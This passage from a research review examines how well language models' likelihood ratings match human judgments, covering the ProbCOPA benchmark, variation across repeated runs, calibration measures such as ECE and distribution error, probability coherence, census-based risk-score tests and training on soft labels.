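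The third test compared low and high reasoning effort, which for Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 meant reasoning budgets of 512 and 4,096 tokens. Kamath and colleagues found no significant change in any model's median on any of the 30 items. This is fairly good evidence against large effects, because the models' answers varied so little that a big shift should have been noticeable. The low setting still allows some reasoning, so the test doesn't show that reasoning makes no difference. Chen, Hull and colleagues instead compared answers before and after reasoning, and did find changes.

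*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) supports a similar conclusion on a related task, translating probability words into numbers. It reports that asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but did not correct their bias relative to people's answers.

### What the reasoning contains

In their written reasoning, the models often consider alternatives to the proposed effect, as the practice items encouraged people to do. Kamath and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen reasoning traces and found such alternatives in 90. For the flat tire, Kimi K2 listed pumping it up, replacing it, taking the bike to a shop and not fixing it at all. The models weren't shown the practice items, but they didn't need them to recognize that other outcomes were possible. The items might still have shown people how much to lower a rating for those outcomes. The traces also may not reflect what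 determined the final rating.

Most models wrote more about items that people disagreed on. These are the rank correlations between the average length of a model's reasoning on an item and two measures of people's responses to it:

| Model | Human disagreement | Human response time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
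| Qwen3 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Grok 4.1 Fast does not return its reasoning, and Claude's figures use total output length instead of reasoning length. People's response times correlated with their disagreement at 0.31, so the length of Gemini's reasoning predicted human disagreement better than response times did. Gemini's processing of an item therefore contains some information about human disagreement, even though its 30 answers vary much less than people's.

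### Thirty runs of one model are not thirty people

In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) raise an objection to their own results on variation, which is that nobody should expect repeated runs of one model to resemble a crowd. In their study, 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B rated someone's ability from 1 to 5 after reading sentences like "Mike can bake a cake" with "even" or "only" added. The model rated every "only" sentence 5 in all 20 runs under each of four layouts of the scale. On a subset of the sentences, its ratings stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2.

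People rated the "only" sentences 4.31 on average. The model's average of 5.00 looks more extreme, but part of the gap arises because its ratings didn't vary, whereas people's average could reach 5 only if nobody gave a lower rating. This problem affects ProbCOPA's medians less.

Meister and colleagues' survey results suggested that a model can predict a distribution of answers even when its own repeated answers don't match it, and newer tests support this. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the 70% option in all 200 runs, but gave the right percentages when asked for the distribution in a single answer. That only required repeating numbers from the prompt, so their test on 100 survey questions is more convincing. Simulating respondents one at a time gave a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real answers, and asking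 for the whole distribution gave 0.22.

Training models to follow instructions seems to make their repeated answers more alike. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a model whose developers have released every stage of its training, and found that its error in sampling from a stated distribution rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 at the end. Two similar models, one with this training and one without, could therefore differ greatly in how much their answers vary, for reasons that have little to do with how well they judge likelihoods.

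The largest comparison comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, who gave 50 models the tasks from 258 published psychology experiments, many of which use graded ratings. When they ran the models repeatedly, GPT-5.2's answers had 72% of the variability of people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% and Claude Opus's only 10%. They then compared two ways of getting a distribution from Gemini, using distances scaled from 0 to 1:

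| Source of the distribution, text experiments | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Ten separate answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro describes how a group of people would answer | 0.11 |
| Equal probability for every possible answer | 0.28 |
| Half of the people compared with the other half | 0.05 |

The first two figures are medians across experiments and the last two are averages, so small differences mean little. Still, Gemini's separate answers look no better than a uniform guess, while its description closes most of the gap to the human level. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found the same advantage for descriptions across 120 combinations of models, datasets and settings. Sampling separate answers was better only for predicting the majority label.

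ProbCOPA's results on variation therefore don't show that the models are unable to predict how people will differ. Asking the models to predict the distribution of human ratings would test that, and would take 210 calls per model instead of 6,300.

The results on distance are partly vulnerable too. Suppose people's ratings follow a bell curve and a model gives their exact median every time. Its expected Wasserstein distance would be:

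| Standard deviation of people's ratings | Model that always gives the median | New group of 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 16 | 7 |
| 30 | 24 | 10 |

This model would look much worse than people despite its perfect medians, especially on the items that people disagree about most. This effect must explain some of the pattern in ProbCOPA. An evaluator can find out how much by subtracting the distance that a constant answer at the human median would get. For example, if people's ratings have a median of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, a model that always answers 85 has a distance of 27. Always answering 60 would give a distance of 16, so the wrong median adds only 11.

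The objection doesn't apply to the difference in medians, which doesn't depend on how much the models' answers vary. But comparing a model with a crowd's median is a demanding test if the model behaves like a single rater. When people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a typical rater is 20 points from the median, so a model that was 20 points away would be no further off than many of the people in the study. It would be useful to know how often the models were further from the median than individual raters were.

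The models rarely chose the middle of the scale on any item. This differs from human behavior even if we treat each model as one person, because people's three-peaked distribution consists of individual ratings, and individuals often chose the middle.

### Conditionals and unmentioned causes

Models and people might also respond differently to the word "effect" in ProbCOPA, which mixes how probable a hypothesis is with how relevant the premise is. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026) studied that distinction using "if" sentences in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds odd, even though the TV probably works, because socks have nothing to do with it.

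Two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 rated 144 such sentences from 0 to 100 on how probable the second half was given the first, how probable the whole sentence was, and how acceptable it was. Each model answered five times. The human ratings came from a 2016 psychology experiment.

When the first half of a sentence supported the second, people rated the whole sentence 69 on average. Qwen 72B came close with 66, while the other three models averaged between 51 and 56. Llama 70B mostly gave very high or very low ratings, which averaged 54, so an average near the middle does not mean that a model favoured middle ratings. As in ProbCOPA, people used the scale more continuously than the models, whose ratings clustered at particular values.

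The two large models' ratings also depended differently on probability and relevance. When Llama 70B gave the second half a probability 10 points higher, it rated the whole sentence about 6.5 points higher, and relevance made almost no difference. For Qwen 72B, the same increase went with a rating only about 2 points higher, while relevance mattered a great deal. People took both into account. The smaller Llama was more sensitive to relevance than the larger one, so greater size did not reliably bring models closer to people.

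If newer models vary in the same way, some of the differences in ProbCOPA may come from how they interpret the word "effect". A model that ignores relevance might rate the item about the story read to the pale girl much higher than one that doesn't. Kamath and colleagues could test this by asking whether the hypothesis is true, without calling it an effect.

The evidence from the "if" sentences is limited because the models are older than ProbCOPA's and some sentences had only three human ratings. Orth and colleagues also compared the models' ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences' words. The rank correlations were only 0.19 to 0.33, so measuring likelihood another way could have produced quite different results.

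Dettki, Wu and Rehder, in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, suggest another reason why people use the middle of the scale more than models do. They compared more than 20 models with people on 11 tasks in which two causes can produce the same effect. Most of the models followed the stated causal rules more strictly, while people seemed to allow for causes nobody had mentioned, which would make them hesitate to call an effect nearly certain or nearly impossible. But the models' reasoning traces in ProbCOPA do include other possibilities, so on those items the difference would have to lie in how much weight models and people give them.

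### Models from 2026

No one appears to have repeated the ProbCOPA study with later models. Its main findings cover the eight models from 2025, and the runs with Opus 4.6 covered only 30 items.

Wu and colleagues provide the closest evidence for newer models, including models released up to April 2026. For each experiment, they squared the correlation between a model's average answers and people's. The objection about samples and populations largely does not apply to this measure, but the measure would not show if a model's answers were all too extreme by the same proportion.

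| Model | Squared correlation, text experiments |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 |
| People (reliability of the human averages) | 0.93 |

The gains between model generations are small, and GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o. Unreliable human ratings can't explain most of the gap between the models' ratings and people's. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people, the new average ratings had a squared correlation of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

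There is also little sign that the models disagreed with people because they were better at the tasks. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy. In those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also agreed with people more in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. The tasks range from moral judgment to predicting how objects move, so the results can't show whether newer models still avoid the middle of the scale on ProbCOPA. But the results make it unlikely that the differences in average judgments had disappeared by April 2026.

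## What human ratings can and cannot show about calibration

Kamath and colleagues connect the models' avoidance of middling ratings to earlier findings that language models are overconfident. A model is overconfident if, for example, the things it calls 90% likely turn out true less than 90% of the time. ProbCOPA can't be used to test this, because its situations are invented and nobody can check what happened next. Kamath and colleagues say that such inferences have no hard labels that would make accuracy meaningful. The human ratings show that models and people disagree, but not which is closer to the truth.

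### Calibration needs outcomes

A model is calibrated if, among all the statements to which it gives the probability *r*, a share *r* are true:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = r) = r

Here *f*(*X*) is the model's probability for item *X*, and *Y* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Few items get exactly the same probability, so evaluators sort the answers into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the model's probabilities and the share of true statements, with each bin *B_m* weighted by its number of items:

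ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |share true in B_m − average probability in B_m|

Suppose a model gives 60 items a probability of 0.9, and 48 of them (80%) are true. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.3, and 12 (30%) are true. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06.

A model can have a low ECE without separating true statements from false ones. In this example, 60 of the 100 statements are true, so a model that gave every statement a probability of 0.6 would have an ECE of 0. The Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, is lower for better predictions. It is 0.19 for the model with two answers and 0.24 for the constant one.

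ECE also needs many items. On a 210-item set like ProbCOPA, a perfectly calibrated model that spread its answers evenly over ten bins would still have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance.

### The target decides the verdict

Now suppose that 100 inference items each have a mean human likelihood of 0.70, and that the majority label for each is "true". Two models each give the same answer to every item:

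| Model's answer | ECE against the majority labels | Gap from the mean ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

By the labels, the model that answers 0.99 is almost perfectly calibrated and the other is badly underconfident. By the ratings, the model that answers 0.70 is perfect and the other is far too extreme. But a majority label of "true" only means that most people accept the hypothesis. If someone could find out how many of the 100 hypotheses were in fact true, the result might be any of these:

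| Hypotheses that are true | ECE of the model that answers 0.70 | ECE of the model that answers 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 85 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 99 | 0.29 | 0 |

The human labels and ratings are the same in every row, so they can't tell us which row is correct.

The best probability for a model to give depends on which human judgment it is meant to predict. Suppose that, for each item, 80% of annotators choose "true" and the mean likelihood rating is 0.70. The model should answer 1.00 if the target is the majority label, 0.80 if it is the label of a randomly chosen annotator, and 0.70 if it is the mean rating.

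### A perfect forecast of people with a poor calibration score

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that majority labels are the wrong target for measuring calibration. They start from the requirement that a model should count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts exactly how people's labels divide. With three labels, expected calibration error (ECE) usually compares the probability a model gives its top label with how often that label matches the majority. Baan and colleagues applied ECE to an oracle, an imaginary model that outputs the share of the 100 annotators who chose each label for each ChaosNLI item.

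The oracle outputs the distribution of human labels, so its top label is always the majority label and its accuracy is 100%. But if 60% of people choose neutral, the oracle gives neutral a probability of only 0.60, and the missing 0.40 counts as error in the expected calibration error (ECE). On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the oracle's ECE was 0.25, so the majority label received 75% of the human labels on average.

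Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model with people item by item:

- Entropy error (EntCE) is the entropy of the model's distribution minus that of people's labels. It is negative if the model is more decisive than people.
- Ranking score (RankCS) is the share of items on which the model puts the labels in the same order of popularity as people do.
- Distribution error (DistCE) is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and people's label shares.

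If people's labels divide 60%, 30% and 10%, three models might score like this (entropy uses natural logarithms):

| Model's probabilities | EntCE | Same order as people? | DistCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.10 | Yes | 0.10 |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | −0.51 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0 | No | 0.50 |

The model that has the labels backwards has a perfect entropy error, so an evaluator should not report that measure alone.

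Other researchers had suggested that ECE could stand in for a distance from the human distribution, and that temperature scaling would improve both. Baan and colleagues tested this with a RoBERTa classifier:

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
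| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Temperature scaling removed almost 80% of the expected calibration error (ECE) but only about 15% of the distance from the human distribution. After scaling, fewer items were very far from the human distribution, but fewer were very close to it too. Baan and colleagues also drew 20 of the 100 human votes for each item and scored them against all 100. These samples had far fewer large errors than RoBERTa did before or after scaling. Their advantage was slightly inflated because the 20 votes were among the 100, but votes from 20 new people would be only about a fifth further off.

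DistCE needs many labels per item. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true distribution. But with a single label per item, DistCE favours a model that puts all its probability on the most popular answer, as Wasserstein distance does with a single rating. The Brier score does not have this flaw, even with one label per item.

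### Keeping ECE but changing the labels

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the criticism of majority labels but keep ECE. They draw a label for each item at random from the annotators' distribution, calculate ECE, and average it over 100 draws. The oracle passes this test because a label it gives probability 0.60 comes up in 60% of the draws.

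Temperature scaling is usually fitted to majority labels, which can worsen calibration where annotators disagree. One small artificial dataset has three clusters, and in the middle one 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE against randomly drawn labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. The majority label is the same throughout the middle cluster, so fitting pushed the model towards certainty there.

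Fitting the correction to annotators' own labels avoids this. Tao and colleagues report that one randomly drawn label per item worked as well as the full distribution on all their benchmarks, including ChaosNLI. The noise in single labels averages out over many items, as it does when ranking models by squared error.

ECE against randomly drawn labels can still miss errors on individual items. Suppose 90% of people choose "true" for half the items and 50% do for the other half. A model that gives "true" a probability of 0.70 on every item has an ECE of 0, even though each of its probabilities is off by 20 points. DistCE would show this error, so the two measures are best used together.

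### Confidence or human variation?

Ordinary ECE can also be defended if a model's probability is meant to express how likely its answer is to match the answer key. When an oracle has the true human distribution and 60% of people choose neutral, neutral is certain to be the majority label, so the oracle should give it a probability of 1.00. ECE correctly treats 0.60 as underconfident, because 0.60 is the share of people who choose neutral rather than the probability that neutral matches the key.

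*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) finds that researchers read the same model output sometimes as the model's chance of being right and sometimes as a forecast of how people's labels will divide. Even standard explanations of calibration leave this unclear. One says that an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time, but the "event" could be the model being right or a person choosing the predicted label.

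A single distribution over labels can't separate predicted disagreement among annotators from uncertainty about which label they will agree on. If a model gives entailment and neutral 0.5 each, it may be predicting that annotators will split evenly, or that they will all choose the same label, with each label equally likely. Giving the model one annotator's label, say neutral, would distinguish the two. The probability of neutral should stay near 0.5 if the model predicted an even split, but rise almost to 1 if it predicted unanimity.

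Baan and colleagues recommend using a model's output distribution to represent variation in human judgments and estimating its chance of error separately, for instance with another model trained to predict its mistakes. They point out that ordinary training on single labels does not reward a classifier for representing uncertainty about whether it is correct. They found no study of whether people trust a model more when its calibration score is better.

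Neither of their readings is the chance that the hypothesis is true, so an evaluator who wants that number has to ask for it.

### People's probabilities can be wrong

A mean rating may differ from how often such hypotheses are true, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove the errors that raters share.

Psychologists have documented many errors in how people judge their own certainty. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) cite research showing that people have little general overconfidence on questions with two options, but a lot when they give numerical ranges. They therefore asked their own annotators to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" rather than give numbers.

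Some errors can be detected even when nobody knows the outcome, because the probabilities of related events must be consistent. For example, the chance of rain plus the chance of cold without rain must equal the chance of rain, cold or both. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) describes experiments in which people judged the probabilities of such events separately. Their estimates for the parts typically added up to more than their estimate for the whole.

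One explanation, the Bayesian Sampler model, is that people call to mind a limited number of cases, *N*, and combine them with a prior centred on 50%. If *θ* is the person's underlying probability and *β* the strength of the prior, the average judgment is

N/(N + 2β) · θ + β/(N + 2β)

With *N* = 8 and *β* = 1, this is 0.8*θ* + 0.1, which pulls every judgment a fifth of the way towards 50%:

| Event | Underlying probability | Average judgment |
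|---|---|---|
| Rain | 40% | 42% |
| Cold without rain | 20% | 26% |
| Rain, cold or both | 60% | 58% |

The parts now add up to 68% but the whole is 58%, even though no judgment is off by more than 6 points. A rival explanation, that noise corrupts the cases people call to mind, predicts much the same pattern.

If ProbCOPA's raters gave an average rating of 86 to a hypothesis that is true 95% of the time, a model that answered 95 would be right but would look too extreme compared with them.

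This pull towards the middle could explain some of the differences in ProbCOPA, but probably not the largest ones. It leaves 50 at 50, so it can't explain an item that people rate 50 and a model rates 90. If people rate an item 60 and its true probability is 90%, the pull would have to move their ratings three-quarters of the way to 50. In such cases, either the model is wrong or people are making some other mistake.

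### Models with similar incoherences

Zhu and Griffiths gave the same kind of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. The models estimated probabilities for 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half mostly about politics, the economy and technology. All four models violated the rules of probability in the same pattern as people, though larger models did so less. When the models answered the same question five times, their answers varied most near 50%, as people's do.

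These models are old, and newer ones may be more coherent. But the result shows how a model could match human ratings closely by making the same mistakes as the raters. An evaluator who used the ratings as the standard would count those mistakes as successes.

Coherence tests can reveal some of these mistakes without data on outcomes, but the most obvious test, checking that the ratings for a hypothesis and its negation add up to 1, would miss the pull towards 50%. A rater who gives the hypothesis 0.8*θ* + 0.1 and its negation 0.8(1 − *θ*) + 0.1 would still pass. A better test for the drought item would be to collect separate ratings for three hypotheses: that the crops perished, that the crops survived but the water became contaminated, and that at least one of the two, crop loss or contamination, happened. The first two ratings should add up to the third.

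Probabilities that pass a coherence test can still be inaccurate. For example, someone who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails is coherent but wrong. Accurate probabilities are always coherent, though, so failing the test proves that at least one of the probabilities is wrong.

### Tests with known frequencies

Wang and colleagues note that probability estimates are easy to evaluate when accurate probabilities are available, as with census data, but that these are rarely available for common-sense reasoning. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, built tests from a US census survey of 3.2 million people. In the main test, a model is given ten facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, and estimates the chance that the person earned more than $50,000. The facts don't determine whether the person earned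 that much, so even a perfect model would have to give many intermediate probabilities.

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models on data about 160,000 people, asking whether each person's income was above a set line. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the letters A and B, which stood for the two answers, and separately asked the model to state a probability as a number. The table gives some of the results. AUC is the chance that a random person above the line gets a higher score than a random person below it, so it measures ranking but not calibration.

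| Model | ECE, letters | AUC, letters | ECE, number | AUC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Decision trees trained on census data | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

When answering with letters, the two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well but made opposite errors. The base version was underconfident by 0.07 on average because its scores were too close to 0.5, while the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 0.22. The other base models' scores also clustered around the middle. Scores near the middle of the scale therefore don't prove that a model is well calibrated, because a model can give them too often.

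Asking the instruction-tuned models for a number removed most of their overconfidence. GPT-4o mini's Brier score fell from 0.24 with letters to 0.16 with numbers. Its score with letters was no better than the 0.23 it would have got by always answering 0.37, the approximate share of people above the line. ProbCOPA's models also gave numbers, so overconfidence in letter probabilities is weak evidence that their ratings were overconfident. These results don't rule out overconfidence in those ratings either, because the models and questions are different.

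Outcomes can also reveal errors that an overall ECE does not show. Two of the models scored Black respondents 0.13 and 0.17 lower on average than Asian respondents whose actual chance of a high income was the same.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) test whether a model can also accurately quantify the uncertainty in its estimates. They computed 178 statistics from data on health, jobs and company finance, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They randomly chose the conditions, such as having diabetes, so the answers are unlikely to appear in training data. Each model gave a probability distribution for the true value of each statistic.

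To put the errors in context, Renda and colleagues compared the models with estimates from a few randomly drawn records. This is how often the estimate of OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth:

| Data | Against 5 records | Against 30 records |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 37% | 9% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 38% |

The models tended to overestimate, and their stated uncertainty was only sometimes a good guide to their errors. For the finance statistics, even the best models captured 80% of the true values only within three standard deviations of their estimates, compared with about 1.3 for a calibrated bell curve. Changing the prompt, the temperature or the reasoning effort made little difference.

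Neither test includes human ratings, so neither can show whether people would be better calibrated than the models. Both also measure knowledge of statistics more than understanding of everyday situations. An evaluator could connect the two kinds of evidence by having people rate census profiles on ProbCOPA's scale. If 85% of the people with a certain profile earned more than $50,000 and raters put the likelihood at 60, a model that answered 85 would match the true frequency but differ from the human ratings by 25 points.

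### Training on human label distributions

Training on label distributions, known as soft labels, is an obvious way to make a model match people. Collecting more labels provides these distributions, but it also corrects wrong majority labels. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects in May 2026, using images of digits.

They took handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and computer-generated images that blend two digits, and collected about six new human judgments per image. The majority label changed for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the generated ones. They then trained small neural networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the new soft labels. For one of the networks, LeNet, accuracy against the new majority labels changed by these percentage points:

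| Images | From correcting the labels | From using soft labels as well |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators agreed | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Handwritten, annotators disagreed | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Generated, annotators agreed | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Generated, annotators disagreed | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Comparing soft labels with the original ones would have suggested that soft labels added 18.8 points on the generated images that annotators agreed on, but 14.8 of those points came from correcting the labels.

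Soft labels had a larger effect on the probabilities. On handwritten digits that annotators disagreed about, the KL divergence of the model's probabilities from people's labels was 2.21 after training on the original labels, 1.66 with corrected labels and 0.67 with soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but KL divergence here measures how closely the model's probabilities match people's labels.

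For handwritten digits, the digit the writer meant is also something like an outcome, and the original labels record it. Measured against the original labels, LeNet's accuracy on the disputed digits was 72.5% without soft labels and about 74% with them, a gain no larger than the variation between training runs. Soft labels thus brought the network's uncertainty much closer to people's but did not clearly make it better at recognising the digit the writer meant.

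The experiment used digits and small networks, not inference items, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that language tasks would give similar results. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) has evidence from text, though also not from inference, using 9,553 comments that each have five labels for the severity of cyberbullying. A model trained on the label distributions consistently predicted them better than models trained without them, even after all the models had the same calibration step. The paper's title nevertheless recommends calibrating a model over retraining it.
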